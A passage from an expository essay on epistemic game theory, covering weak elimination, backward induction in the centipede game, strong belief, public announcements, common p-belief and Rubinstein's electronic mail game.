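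A problem arises when all the orders must hold together. Ann must then rank people who satisfy one order below people who satisfy two, those below people who satisfy three, and so on without end, but her list of layers is finite. If a player has at least two strategies that really differ, no state satisfies every order in a complete model whose beliefs vary continuously with the type. *Common assumption of rationality* later described complete models without that continuity in which every order holds and the players choose only strategies that survive weak elimination. Each of these has the same types and beliefs as some continuous model, so the impossibility seems to come from a technical choice about which types count as close. *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption* (Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi, 2016) questions the rule that the layers may not overlap.

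### Believing that much and no more

Halpern and Pass need only ordinary probabilities. They define a series of conditions that specify what a player believes and require that she believe nothing more. At level 1 she is rational and gives positive probability to every combination of the others' strategies. At each higher level she is rational, is sure that the others meet the condition one level below, and gives positive probability to everything they might play if they meet it.

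In the safe-or-risky game this runs as follows:

| Level | Ann allows for | Ann may play | Bob allows for | Bob may play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, r | safe | safe, risky | l, r |
| 2 | l, r | safe | safe | l |
| 3 | l | safe, risky | safe | l |

A player could choose the risky row again at level 3, but not at levels 1 and 2. Halpern and Pass prove that a strategy survives k rounds of weak elimination exactly when a player could choose it at every level up to k. Models with finitely many states are enough for this result, whereas a complete model needs uncountably many.

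Ann cannot be at all three levels at once, because level 1 requires her to give r some probability and level 3 requires her to give it none. The result therefore explains each round of the procedure by a different hypothetical player. This describes weak elimination correctly, but unlike common belief in rationality, it is not a state of mind that a person could have. Cubitt and Sugden instead change the procedure. Theirs deletes more strategies than strict elimination does and avoids the conceptual trouble with weak elimination.

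### The centipede game

In a game played in turns, a strategy is a complete plan. It says what a player would do at each of her turns, including turns that her own earlier moves prevent. Robert Rosenthal published the best-known example in 1981. In this short version, Ann and Bob alternate, and whoever is to move can stop the game or pass:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at turn 1** | 2 | 1 |
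| **Bob stops at turn 2** | 1 | 4 |
| **Ann stops at turn 3** | 4 | 3 |
| **Nobody stops** | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the last turn. At turn 3 Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she stops. Bob therefore expects 3 from passing at turn 2, so he stops and takes 4. Ann then expects 1 from passing at turn 1, so she stops and takes 2. The game ends at once, although both would do better if it ran on to turn 3.

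The elimination theorem does not give this result. In the table of complete plans, Ann's plan of passing twice is strictly dominated by a mixture that stops at once with probability one quarter and otherwise passes and then stops. Once that plan is removed, no remaining plan is strictly dominated. For Bob, stopping only weakly dominates passing, because his plan makes no difference if Ann stops first. So the theorem does not rule out Ann passing and Bob passing after her.

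We get backward induction by testing each choice at its own turn, assuming the game has reached that turn. Bicchieri and Schulte show that if players see all earlier moves, repeatedly removing strategies that are strictly dominated at some turn leaves exactly the strategies that backward induction allows. The difficulty lies in assuming the game has reached each turn, because rational players would never reach some of them.

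### Aumann's theorem and the surprised player

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction in games of this type, where no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the result. Each state of his model specifies a complete plan for every player. A player is rational at a turn if there is no other plan that she knows would give her a higher payoff from that turn on. Aumann requires players to be rational at every turn, whether or not the game will reach it. In the centipede game, Ann therefore plans to stop at turn 3 in every state. Bob knows that, so he plans to stop at turn 2. Ann knows that, so she stops at turn 1.

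Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri and Kaushik Basu had argued that such reasoning undermines itself. If Bob knows everything in the last paragraph, he knows that Ann will stop at turn 1. If he gets to move, she has passed, and something he "knew" was false. He therefore cannot know both that rationality is common knowledge and that it is his turn, yet the argument that Ann will stop relies on what he would do on that turn. Reny concluded that common knowledge of rationality can hold throughout a game only if play by backward induction reaches every turn.

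*Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* attributes paradoxes of this sort to a confusion between the conclusions of an analysis and assumptions about behaviour. This distinction explains why Ann remains free to pass regardless of what a theorist has concluded, but not what Bob should think if she does.

Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that Bob might reasonably change his mind about Ann, and that this could make passing sensible. The centipede payoffs support his argument if we assume that the players start with common belief in rationality rather than common knowledge of it. Suppose Bob is at first certain that Ann will stop at once, because he thinks she expects him to stop. If she passes, he decides that he misjudged her and gives her an even chance of passing again, so passing is worth 4.5 to him and stopping 4. Ann foresees this, so she passes, he passes, and she stops at turn 3 with 4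 for herself and 3 for him. Both players chose rationally given their beliefs at the time, and at the start each believed that the other was rational, that the other believed this, and so on through every order.

That story cannot happen with common knowledge. Knowledge is never false, so Ann's pass could not contradict anything Bob knew. He would still know that she will stop at turn 3, so he would stop, and she would know that passing gets her 1. Common knowledge and common belief of ordinary rationality therefore allow different choices in this game, although they allow the same choices in simultaneous games.

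Robert Stalnaker showed that common knowledge is not enough in general either. Joseph Halpern later illustrated his point with a five-state model of a game like the joint project, played in turns. Ann can quit, for 2 each, or continue. Bob can then stop, for 1 each, or go on, and Ann finally spoils, for 0 each, or builds, for 3 each. Backward induction leads to 3 each. But suppose Ann plans to quit, and Bob plans to stop if she doesn't. If she continued, he would be so surprised that he would no longer be sure of her last move, and he would prefer a certain 1 to a gamble between 0 and 3. Ann would in fact build, but she knows Bob would stop, so she quits. Each player's plan is rational at each turn, given what that player would believe then, and all this is common knowledge, yet they get only 2 each. Bob's reaction corresponds to the layered belief that ranked spoiling above building.

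Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's example do not contradict each other, because Aumann and Stalnaker judge plans by different beliefs. Aumann judges the choice at every turn by what the players know in the actual state. In that state, Bob knows that Ann would build, so stopping counts as irrational. Stalnaker judges each choice by what the player would believe on reaching that turn. Aumann calls a sentence such as "if Bob had to move, he would stop" a "substantive conditional", meaning that it is neither a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, nor a counterfactual about how things would stand had Ann moved differently. Boudewijn de Bruin reads the theorem as a claim about what players know before the game begins, which seems the safest reading.

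Other writers defend backward induction by assuming only that, at every turn, it is common knowledge that everybody will be rational *from then on*. This avoids the contradiction, because Bob can believe that Ann made a mistake at turn 1 and will make no more. But he must then assume that her past moves are no evidence about her future ones, which is reasonable after one odd move but not after she has passed twenty-five times in a hundred-turn centipede game.

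### Strong belief

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi (2002) took the opposite view, that a player should try to make sense of surprising moves. In their terms, Bob *strongly believes* that Ann is rational if he believes it at the start and keeps believing it as long as her moves leave it possible.

Ann can rationally pass at turn 1 of the centipede game if she gives Bob's passing a probability above one third and intends to stop at turn 3. If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he explains her pass this way and expects her to stop at turn 3, so he stops at turn 2. If Ann foresees this, she stops at turn 1. The same principle rules out Stalnaker's outcome in the joint project. Continuing and then spoiling always gives Ann less than quitting, so if she is rational and continues, she intends to build. Bob should therefore continue, and they get 3 each.

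Both results match backward induction. Battigalli proved in 1997 that the outcome matches in every game where players see all earlier moves and no player's payoffs tie, although the plans may differ at turns the players never reach.

Strong belief can also rule out outcomes that backward induction allows. Suppose Ann can end the game with 2 for each player or enter a simultaneous game with Bob. In that game, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if they play u and l, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3 if they play d and r, and both get nothing otherwise. Entering makes sense for Ann only if she gives l a probability of at least two thirds and plans to play u. If Bob interprets her entry this way, he plays l, so she enters and gets 3. Backward induction alone also allows her to stay out because she expects d and r. Brandenburger and colleagues describe their notion of assuming an event as the counterpart of strong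 belief for games written as tables. Their impossibility result has no analogue in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's account, where all orders of strong belief can hold at once.

Whether Bob should reason this way depends as much on why Ann passed as on the payoffs. If she passed by mistake, he should expect her to move sensibly next time. If she just likes passing, strong belief will lead him to stop at turn 2 and get 4, when passing would have earned him 6.

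## Where common knowledge of rationality could come from

Ann may be able to tell that she is rational by comparing her choice with her own beliefs. She cannot check Bob's rationality this way, let alone what Bob believes about her. So common knowledge of their rationality requires more than both being rational. They might tell each other that they are rational, or share reasons from which each can work it out.

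### Announcing it

The logician Johan van Benthem (2007), in *Rational Dynamics and Epistemic Logic in Games*, starts from an old puzzle. Two of three children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the others' faces but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is dirty, which all three already know because each sees a dirty face. He asks whether anyone knows if she is dirty, and nobody does. When he asks again, both dirty children know. Each reasons that if she were clean, the one dirty child she sees would have seen two clean faces and known the first time that she was the dirty one.

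The father's statement makes common knowledge of something every child already knew, that at least one face is dirty, and this is enough to start the reasoning. His statement rules out one of the eight possible combinations of clean and dirty faces, the one in which every face is clean. The children's first "I don't know" rules out the three with a single dirty face. When the two dirty children then say that they know, only the true combination is left.

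Van Benthem treats the elimination of strategies in the same way. In his main example, with the players renamed Ann and Bob, the payoffs are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | Ann 2, Bob 3 | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |
| **e** | Ann 0, Bob 2 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **f** | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 4 | Ann 2, Bob 0 |

Ann and Bob have each chosen a strategy in private, so there are nine possible states, and each player knows only their own choice. They now take turns announcing that they know of no better strategy than the one they have chosen. Bob could not truthfully say this if he had chosen c, because a gives him a higher payoff in every row, so his announcement rules out c. Ann could not then truthfully say the same if she had chosen f, because d gives her a higher payoff against both a and b, so her announcement rules out f. Bob's second announcement rules out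 b, and Ann's second rules out e. Only the state (d, a) remains, and further announcements change nothing.

Van Benthem proved that in every finite game this process leaves exactly the strategies that survive elimination when only pure strategies count as dominators. At the end it is common knowledge that both players are rational. He calls a statement "self-fulfilling" if repeating it makes it common knowledge in this way. The children's statement of ignorance is "self-refuting", because repeating it eventually makes it false.

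Announcing the stronger sentence "my choice may be the best of all" can remove more strategies. He gives a game in which no pure strategy strictly dominates another, so the weaker announcement removes nothing. The stronger one removes a row and a column at once, and repeating it leaves a single cell. Repeating the stronger announcement amounts to Pearce's procedure, which removes strategies that are never a best response.

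Several announcements are needed because each makes it common knowledge only that the speaker was rational given what she knew when she spoke. Suppose Ann has chosen f because she expects Bob to choose c. Before Bob speaks, she can truthfully say that she knows of no better choice. After he speaks, she knows that d would have been better, so she can no longer say this. The theorem does not cover her because it concerns players whose actual choices survive every round. Announcements can therefore make it common knowledge that everyone is rational only if everyone's choice survives every round.

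Ann could change her mind and play d. Her announcement would then be more like a promise about how she will choose than a report of a choice she has made. In *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, Apt and Zvesper show that reports lead to the same result as the promises in their protocol described earlier, including in infinite games, provided that the standard compares a player's choice with all her original strategies. Under the local standard, which any choice can pass, reports eliminate no strategies.

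It is harder to explain why anyone should believe the announcements, since a Bob who picks columns at random can also say that he is rational. Apt and Zvesper's protocol rules out false announcements by assumption. It must already be common knowledge that the speakers tell the truth and that everyone is listening. This may be easier to get than common knowledge of rationality, since people can see who is in the room, but the players must still have it before the announcements begin.

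Van Benthem prefers to read the exchange as a "virtual conversation" that each player goes through in her head, so nobody needs to speak or be trusted. But Ann learns something from Bob's imagined announcement only if she has reason to think he would make it and that he is imagining the same conversation.

### When a message reaches only some players

Players also need common knowledge of the payoffs, which depends as much on who receives each message as on its content. *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies* (Witzel, Apt and Zvesper, 2018) still assumes common knowledge of rationality, but each player starts out knowing only her own payoffs and can truthfully disclose them to the groups she belongs to.

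One of their games has three players. Ann gets 1 if she plays D and 0 if she plays U, whatever the others do. Bob gets 1 if he plays L when Ann plays U or R when Ann plays D, and otherwise 0. Charles gets 1 if he plays A when Bob plays R or B when Bob plays L, and otherwise 0. If the three disclose their payoffs in one conference call, everybody can see that Ann will play D, that Bob will therefore play R, and that Charles should play A.

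Suppose instead that they make three separate calls, one for each pair, and disclose the same payoffs. Charles knows everyone's payoffs, as he did after the conference call, and he knows that Ann will play D. But he did not hear Ann's call with Bob. For all he knows, Bob doesn't know Ann's payoffs and will play L in case she plays U. So Charles cannot rule out B.

Witzel and colleagues give a general rule for which strategies a player can exclude. They run the elimination for each group she belongs to, using only what that group has heard together, then combine the results and let her do one more round by herself. This never removes a strategy that survives ordinary elimination, but it may leave some that ordinary elimination removes. In their setting, a player can find out what another has heard only by hearing it with him. So if Charles knows that Bob knows Ann's payoffs, the three must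 have heard them together, and the payoffs are common knowledge among them.

They do not analyse messages that may be lies. They note that such messages prove nothing by themselves, and that analysing them would require further assumptions, such as probabilities for what a given statement means.

### Reasons that everyone can see

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how common knowledge arises, before game theorists took up the subject. According to Cubitt and Sugden's *Common knowledge, salience and convention*, the idea entered mainstream game theory only through later, independent formulations, so some of the most valuable parts of Lewis's account went unnoticed.

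On his definition, a proposition p is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds such that:

- everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone that p.

"A indicates p to Ann" means that if Ann has reason to believe that A holds, this gives her reason to believe p.

Suppose an organiser reads the payoff table aloud to Ann and Bob, who are sitting together. Ann has reason to believe that this is happening, and so that these are the payoffs. She also has reason to believe that Bob can hear the organiser. If she has reason to think that he draws the same conclusions from this as she does, then she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that these are the payoffs. The same step can be repeated for what Bob has reason to believe about her, and so on indefinitely. Lewis's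 chain consists of reasons that are available to people whether or not they think of them, so people with finite minds can have all of these reasons without working through every step.

This works well for the payoffs. It is much less clear what the state of affairs A could be for rationality, since no organiser can read out that Ann and Bob respond well to their beliefs. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, avoid this problem by building the standard of rationality into the players' shared reasoning, which they call "common reason". Each player endorses this reasoning and has reason to believe whatever follows from it. From any of its conclusions, the players can also infer that each of them has reason to believe that conclusion. Its axioms are rules of choice, one for each player, that determine which strategies are permissible given what the others might do. It also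 includes the inference that if a player has reason to believe that a strategy is impermissible for him, he will not play it.

In van Benthem's game, this reasoning leaves only d and a permissible. Strategy c is impermissible for Bob whatever Ann does, so he has reason to believe this and will not play c. Given that, f is impermissible for Ann, who will not play it. Then b is impermissible for Bob, and finally e is impermissible for Ann. These are the usual elimination steps, but here the players themselves can make the inferences, which the proofs of the elimination theorem do not require.

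### Two drivers on a three-lane road

Cubitt and Sugden were also trying to solve a problem with the standard form of common knowledge of rationality, which they take from a 1987 paper by Aumann. In his models, it is common knowledge which strategies are played in at least one state and which are played in none. This causes no trouble as long as rationality only means maximising expected utility. Cubitt and Sugden add two requirements on a player's beliefs. She must treat the choices of different opponents as independent, and she must be cautious, which here means giving positive probability to every strategy that is rational for an opponent and zero probability to the rest.

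Their simplest case comes from British roads that once had a middle lane for overtaking in both directions. Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and each has a chance to overtake at the same moment. Each is indifferent between staying in lane and overtaking safely:

| | Bob stays in | Bob pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays in** | 1 each | 1 each |
| **Ann pulls out** | 1 each | 0 each |

If pulling out is rational for both players, each must give positive probability to the other pulling out. Pulling out is then worth less than 1 on average, while staying in is worth exactly 1, so pulling out is rational for neither. If pulling out is rational for neither, each is certain that the other will stay in. Pulling out is then worth 1, the same as staying in, so it is rational for both. Both cases are contradictory, so pulling out must be rational for exactly one player.

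But the game is symmetric. Ann and Bob may know of a local custom that gives priority to northbound traffic, which would explain how they know who is entitled to pull out. In the standard model, however, this is common knowledge even if nothing distinguishes them, and they could not work it out by reasoning about the payoffs.

The problem is worse with three players. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying in an isolated hotel, where each can eat in his room or in the restaurant. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. As on the road, the restaurant is a rational choice for each man if and only if it is not one for the man he is avoiding. If it is rational for Tom, it is not rational for Dick, so it is rational for Harry, and so it is not rational for Tom. Assuming that it is not rational for Tom also leads to a contradiction, so no standard model of this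 game exists.

Common reason proves less and avoids both problems. In the road example, it shows that staying in is permissible for both drivers, because staying in is worth 1 whatever happens. Proving that Ann may pull out requires first proving that Bob won't, and proving that she may not requires proving that Bob might. Whether Bob may pull out depends on Ann in the same way, so pulling out is neither provably permissible nor provably impermissible for either driver. The same circularity arises for all three guests in the hotel restaurant example.

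Cubitt and Sugden prove that their models are consistent for every finite game and every coherent set of choice rules. They also prove that when common reason classifies every strategy, the standard models with cautious and independent beliefs give the same answer. But their models sometimes leave strategies unclassified. For example, a driver can't use them to determine whether she may pull out.

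None of this undermines the elimination theorem, which requires neither caution nor independence. When rationality does not require them, a standard model exists for every finite game, so it is reasonable to conclude that the puzzle comes from this particular kind of caution. The more lasting contribution is to show what players could work out, step by step, from a shared standard of choice. It remains an assumption that they all endorse the same standard and attribute it to one another.

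### Why individual rationality is not enough

Kadane and Larkey, who treat an opponent's rationality as an empirical question, argued in 1982 that a player does not need common knowledge of rationality. To choose in a one-time game, Ann needs only a probability for each of Bob's moves. Her other beliefs about him, including those about his rationality and his beliefs about her, can be averaged out in forming these probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's game with rows x, y, z and columns l, c, r, suppose she thinks there is one chance in four that Bob is careless and plays r, and that otherwise he is equally likely to play l or c. Her probabilities for l, c and r are then 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. Her expected payoffs are 1.5 from x, 1.75 from y and 1 from z, so she plays y. If she thinks he is as likely to be careless as not, z has the highest expected payoff, 2.

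She has made a sensible choice in each case without asking whether rationality is common knowledge. In the second case she has chosen a strategy that elimination removes.

Spohn replies, in effect, that this leaves out the interesting part. If a player's expectations are given, choosing is an ordinary maximisation problem, whereas game theory is supposed to explain which expectations intelligent people can rationally have about one another. Many game theorists do want such an explanation, but that does not show that rationality determines those expectations. Kadane and Larkey seem to be right that a player who doubts her opponent's rationality has made no mistake.

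The economist Herbert Gintis made a related argument in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009). Rationality as Savage's axioms describe it is a property of one person's preferences, so bringing rational people together does not by itself give them shared beliefs. Gintis looks to social norms and culture to explain the common expectations people do have. The logical part of his argument, that individual rationality does not imply shared beliefs, is beyond dispute. In state 4 of Bonanno's five-state model, Ann and Bob are both rational, but Ann is certain that the state is 5, where Bob is not rational.

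Ken Binmore doubted that even ideal reasoners could reach common knowledge of rationality. According to Cubitt and Sugden, his work from 1987 and 1988 represented each player as a computer program that tries to simulate the other's reasoning before it chooses. Each simulation contains a simulation of the simulator, without end, and Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal". His result depends on modelling reasoning as simulation. In Cubitt and Sugden's own models, reasoning stops after finitely many steps, partly because it can leave a question unanswered.

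Brian Skyrms (1990) modelled players as reaching a decision gradually. Each is uncertain of her own final choice. She works out which strategies do well against the other's current probabilities, shifts her own probabilities towards those strategies, and repeats. But Ann can follow Bob's shifts only if she knows his starting probabilities and how he adjusts them, so this kind of deliberation also needs some common knowledge at the start.

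### An ideal case, or a shared past

One can defend the assumption without believing it is ever exactly true. Cubitt and Sugden compare it to frictionless surfaces in mechanics and perfect competition in economics, which are useful although neither exists in reality. Aumann's 1995 paper on backward induction calls it an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice, and adds that where it fails, the backward-induction choice may be irrational. This view is consistent with the proof, which shows only what follows if the assumption holds.

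Common knowledge of rationality is a useful idealization when players who have only some of the orders of belief still act almost as it predicts. This is true of the squared-distance game. Rational players with five orders of belief in rationality can pick nothing above 8.8, and with ten orders nothing above 1.2, so the ideal prediction of 0 is a good approximation. In van Benthem's game, missing only the last order can change the outcome. If Ann has two orders of belief in rationality instead of three, e survives elimination, and she may play it hoping for 4 and get 0.

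Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2010) offer a different defence. Players meet in a context, such as a shared history or a set of conventions, which leads them to rule out some beliefs. Two people who have played bridge together every week for twenty years may well each be sure that the other plays sensibly and knows that they do too. A model in which rationality is common belief then describes these two people, but not necessarily strangers.

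Past experience with one another may be the most realistic source of common knowledge of rationality. But if Ann has learned from experience that Bob is rational, she has usually also learned what he tends to do, and can predict him without eliminating any strategies. The elimination theorem is most useful when people trust one another's judgment but have never seen the particular game.

### Can a model leave every belief open?

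If context matters this much, one might want a model without any, in which players rule out nothing that the payoffs and the logic of belief allow. Such a model is hard to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the simplest model of a game with rows u and d and columns l and r, which has one state per cell. Ann knows only her row and Bob only his column. In every state, Ann therefore knows that Bob does not know her choice, although nothing in the game justifies her certainty.

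We can add a fifth state, in which Ann has chosen u and Bob knows it, and let Ann consider it possible. But then, in the original state with u and l, Bob knows that Ann does not know he will choose l, which is another unexplained certainty. Each such repair introduces a new unexplained certainty, and no finite model is free of them.

When beliefs are probabilities, an infinite model can contain every other type model, as Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 and Brandenburger and Dekel in 1993. Their construction, the universal type space, has a type for every infinite sequence of beliefs in which the levels agree with one another. For models that represent knowledge by sets of possible states, no universal model exists unless one restricts the language that describes what the players know.

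Counting types explains part of the difference. Suppose a belief is the set of the other's types that a player considers possible, and that Ann and Bob each need a type for every such set. Any collection with more than one member has more non-empty subsets than members, as Georg Cantor proved for infinite collections. So if Bob has more than one type, Ann must have more types than Bob, and by the same argument Bob must have more than Ann, which is impossible. Probabilistic beliefs avoid this problem because a suitable infinite space has no more probability distributions than points.

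Asking only for the sets that one can describe in some precise language does not avoid the problem if that language contains first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "every" and "some". Such a language can describe the set of Ann's types that are certain that Bob's assumption is wrong. By Brandenburger and Keisler's paradox, set out earlier, no model has both a type of Bob that assumes exactly this set and a type of Ann that is certain that he does.

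Mariotti, Meier and Piccione (2005) avoided this by requiring types only for compact sets of the other player's types, and they constructed a model that has all the required types. The set behind the paradox cannot be compact in their model, because the contradiction would otherwise return.

A model can contain every coherent series of probabilistic beliefs, but not every set-valued belief that players could put into words. Neither fact makes the elimination theorem's assumption more likely to be true. The universal type space contains types of Ann with common belief in rationality, and also types that think Bob is careless, or that he thinks she is, and it gives no reason to expect one kind over another. It also leaves out players who have never thought of some option. A type assigns probabilities to a fixed list of strategies, but a player who has overlooked one of Bob's strategies has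 no belief about it, not even that it is improbable.

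## How much doubt about others changes the prediction

Even people who know each other well may not be quite certain of each other's rationality. Suppose Ann is rational but gives probability e to Bob being irrational, in which case he might do anything. With the remaining probability, she thinks he is rational and has the same degree of doubt about her. When e = 0, this is common belief in rationality. How quickly the prediction weakens as e grows depends on the game, and we can work it out for the two main examples from the first section.

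### Two calculations

In the three-by-three game, only an irrational Bob plays column r. Ann's row z pays her 4 against r and nothing against l or c. An even mixture of x and y pays 2 against l, 2 against c and 0.5 against r. So the mixture beats z by 2 if Bob plays l or c, and falls short of it by 3.5 if he plays r. Since Ann gives r a probability of at most e, the mixture does better on average whenever

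2(1 − e) > 3.5e,

which means whenever e is below 4/11, or about 36%. One of x and y must then beat z too.

Ann must put the probability that Bob is irrational at 4/11 or more for z to be a best response. At exactly 4/11, z is a best response if she gives l a probability of 9/22, c 5/22 and r 4/11, since all three rows then have an expected payoff of 16/11. Most beliefs about how a rational Bob would play require more doubt. If she thinks that a rational Bob is equally likely to play l or c, z becomes a best response only when the probability of r reaches 40%.

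In the number game with squared losses, Ann does best by picking two thirds of the number she expects from Bob on average. An irrational Bob might pick 100. Let M be the highest number that a rational player can choose. The most Ann can expect from Bob is then (1 − e)M + 100e, so

M = (2/3)((1 − e)M + 100e).

Moving the terms with M to one side gives M(1 + 2e)/3 = 200e/3, and therefore

M = 200e/(1 + 2e).

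| Doubt e | Highest rational pick in the number game | Ann's possible rows in the three-by-three game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x, y |
| 1% | 2.0 | x, y |
| 10% | 16.7 | x, y |
| 25% | 33.3 | x, y |
| 50% | 50 | x, y, z |
| 100% | 66.7 | x, y, z |

A doubt of 10% does not change the prediction in the first game, but in the second it widens the prediction from exactly 0 to a range from 0 to 16.7.

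Part of the difference comes from the payoff margins. Against any belief about l and c alone, z gives Ann at least 2 less than her best row, and a small chance of r cannot make up for that. In the number game, a pick just above the ceiling lowers the payoff only slightly, by about a tenth of a point for a pick of 67 when the ceiling is 66.7. Any doubt at all therefore brings back some of the numbers that each round removed.

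The other part is the length of the chain. If e is 10% and Ann thought that a rational Bob would pick 0, she would pick at most 6.7. The other 10 points in her maximum come from her allowing for his doubts about her, for his allowing for her doubts about him, and so on. Each step adds a bit less than two thirds as much as the one before, so the total stays moderate. If the target were 0.99 of the other's number, common belief in rationality would still imply a pick of 0, but a rational player with a doubt of only 1% could pick almost 50.

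A prediction that takes several rounds of elimination can still tolerate considerable doubt if every round does. In van Benthem's game from the last section, elimination takes four rounds and leaves only d and a. The first round does not depend on beliefs about the other player. The second holds for any doubt below 60%, the third for any below 25% and the fourth for any below 50%. So the prediction holds as long as e is below 25%. Above that, Bob can rationally play b, because he may give probability one quarter to Ann's playing f, and one of Ann's eliminated rows then survives elimination too.

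### Belief with probability p

In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced the usual way to state assumptions that allow for doubt. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to the fact that everyone does, and so on without end. A doubt of e about rationality corresponds to p = 1 − e.

The words "and so on" are ambiguous here. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that equivalent definitions of common knowledge become very different when "knows" is replaced by "believes with probability p". Someone who is certain of each of ten statements is certain of all ten together. But Ann can give each of ten statements about Bob a probability of 90% and still be certain that at least one is false, if she is sure that no two are false together. Monderer and Samet's notion, like the calculations above,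 avoids this problem by having her give probability p to the single event that Bob meets all the conditions.

*Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* shows that for every finite game there is a threshold probability below 1 such that, if the payoffs and the players' rationality are common p-belief for any p above it, the players choose only strategies that survive elimination. The threshold is below 1 because elimination in a finite game has finitely many rounds, each with a positive margin, so there is a smallest margin. The threshold is 7/11 in the three-by-three game and 3/4 in van Benthem's.

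The number game has infinitely many strategies and no such threshold. Hu's *On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality* (2007) covers games of this kind, with compact strategy sets, and proves that the strategies compatible with common p-belief in rationality come close to the survivors as p approaches 1. In the number game, 200e/(1 + 2e) shrinks to 0 as e does. How close p must be to 1 for a useful prediction depends on the game.

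A rough estimate needs only two numbers from the payoff table. Suppose an eliminated strategy pays at least ε less than the best reply, whatever a player believes about the strategies still in play. Against an irrational opponent, it can pay at most W more, where W is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. So the strategy stays eliminated as long as the doubt e satisfies eW < (1 − e)ε. In the three-by-three game, ε is 2 and W is 4, which guarantees the prediction for any doubt below one third, compared with the exact figure of 36%. *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) proves a bound of this form that also holds when players are unsure of the payoffs.

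### Doubts about what the others want

Ann may trust Bob's judgment and still be unsure of his payoffs. From the outside, doubt about his payoffs looks like doubt about his judgment, since a choice that is foolish under the payoffs in the table may be excellent under slightly different ones. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, found that when players have such doubts, rationality justifies only the first round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies. After that round, it justifies removing only strictly dominated ones.

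The first round of elimination still holds because it doesn't require Ann to predict what Bob will do. She knows her own payoffs, and if she gives each of Bob's choices some positive probability, she avoids her weakly dominated strategies. Later rounds depend on what she expects Bob to avoid, and she is no longer quite sure of that. A small enough doubt won't change her choice if one strategy is strictly better than another, but it can if the two are tied.

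In the joint project from the section on weak dominance, weak elimination predicts 3 for each player, but only because Bob completely rules out that Ann will spoil. If she quits, he gets 2 either way, so his choice depends only on the cases in which she doesn't. Stopping is better for him if he thinks spoiling is more than twice as likely as building, however unlikely both are. He may well think so, because if Ann passes up the safe 2, her payoffs may not be what he supposed. If she expects him to stop, she quits. Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure removes only "spoil", so it leaves this outcome possible.

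In 1994 Tilman Börgers derived the same procedure from the different assumption that the payoffs, the players' rationality and their caution (giving every choice of the others some probability) are all common p-belief with p close to 1. This assumption also resolves Samuelson's puzzle about the safe and risky rows. Ann gives r a probability of 1%, so she plays safe. Bob is 99% sure that she will, so he plays l. Ann can therefore be 99% sure that he plays l without ruling out r.

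The procedure also applies to games played in turns. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that in games where players see all earlier moves and payoffs do not tie, it leaves exactly the plans that are compatible with common belief in rationality at the start of play. In the short centipede game, it removes only Ann's plan of passing twice. If Bob sees Ann pass unexpectedly, he can conclude that he was wrong about her payoffs or about her rationality, and either conclusion has the same effect on his choice.

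The result depends on how one models the doubt. In de Bruin's logic of approximately known payoffs, Bob still *knows* that Ann won't spoil, so he goes on. Ann cannot be sure that he has any reason to prefer going on, so she may quit or build. In *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty*, Frick and Romm examined games in which the payoffs also depend on an unknown state of the world. Whether Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure still describes the outcome in these games is very sensitive to how doubts about the players relate to uncertainty about that state.

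### The electronic mail game

So far, small doubts have had small effects, except where payoffs tied. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, which seems to be a counterexample, the players have common knowledge of rationality throughout but lack common knowledge of the payoffs, though the game is often used to illustrate the limits of common knowledge in general.

In the version that Germano and colleagues use, Ann and Bob each decide whether to attack. A player who doesn't attack gets 0. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. In good conditions, each player gets 0.4 if both attack, and a player who attacks alone loses 0.6. In bad conditions, a player who attacks always loses. Only Ann sees the conditions. If they are good, her computer sends Bob a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with probability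 one half, and the exchange ends when one fails. Each player then sees how many messages his or her computer has sent and received.

In good conditions, attacking pays 0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) on average, where q is the probability that the other attacks. So it is worthwhile only if q is at least 60%. The elimination then runs as follows:

1. If conditions are bad, Ann does not attack.
2. If Bob has received nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 1/2 at the outset) or the first message got lost (1/4). He gives bad conditions a probability of two thirds, so he does not attack.
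3. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost (1/2) or Bob's reply did (1/4). She gives a probability of two thirds to his having received nothing, in which case he won't attack. So she does not attack either.
4. If Bob has received one message and sent one, he gives a probability of two thirds to Ann's being in the position of step 3, and so on for every number of messages.

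Neither player ever attacks, even after a thousand messages. By then both know that conditions are good, both know that the other knows this, and so on through about a thousand orders. If it were common knowledge that conditions are good, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

A more reliable network would not help. Even if it lost only 1% of messages, the exchange would still end with a loss, and each player would have to guess whether their own last message was lost or the reply to it was. Their own message is slightly more likely to be the lost one (50.3%), because the reply could be lost only if their message arrived. So q still could not reach 60%.

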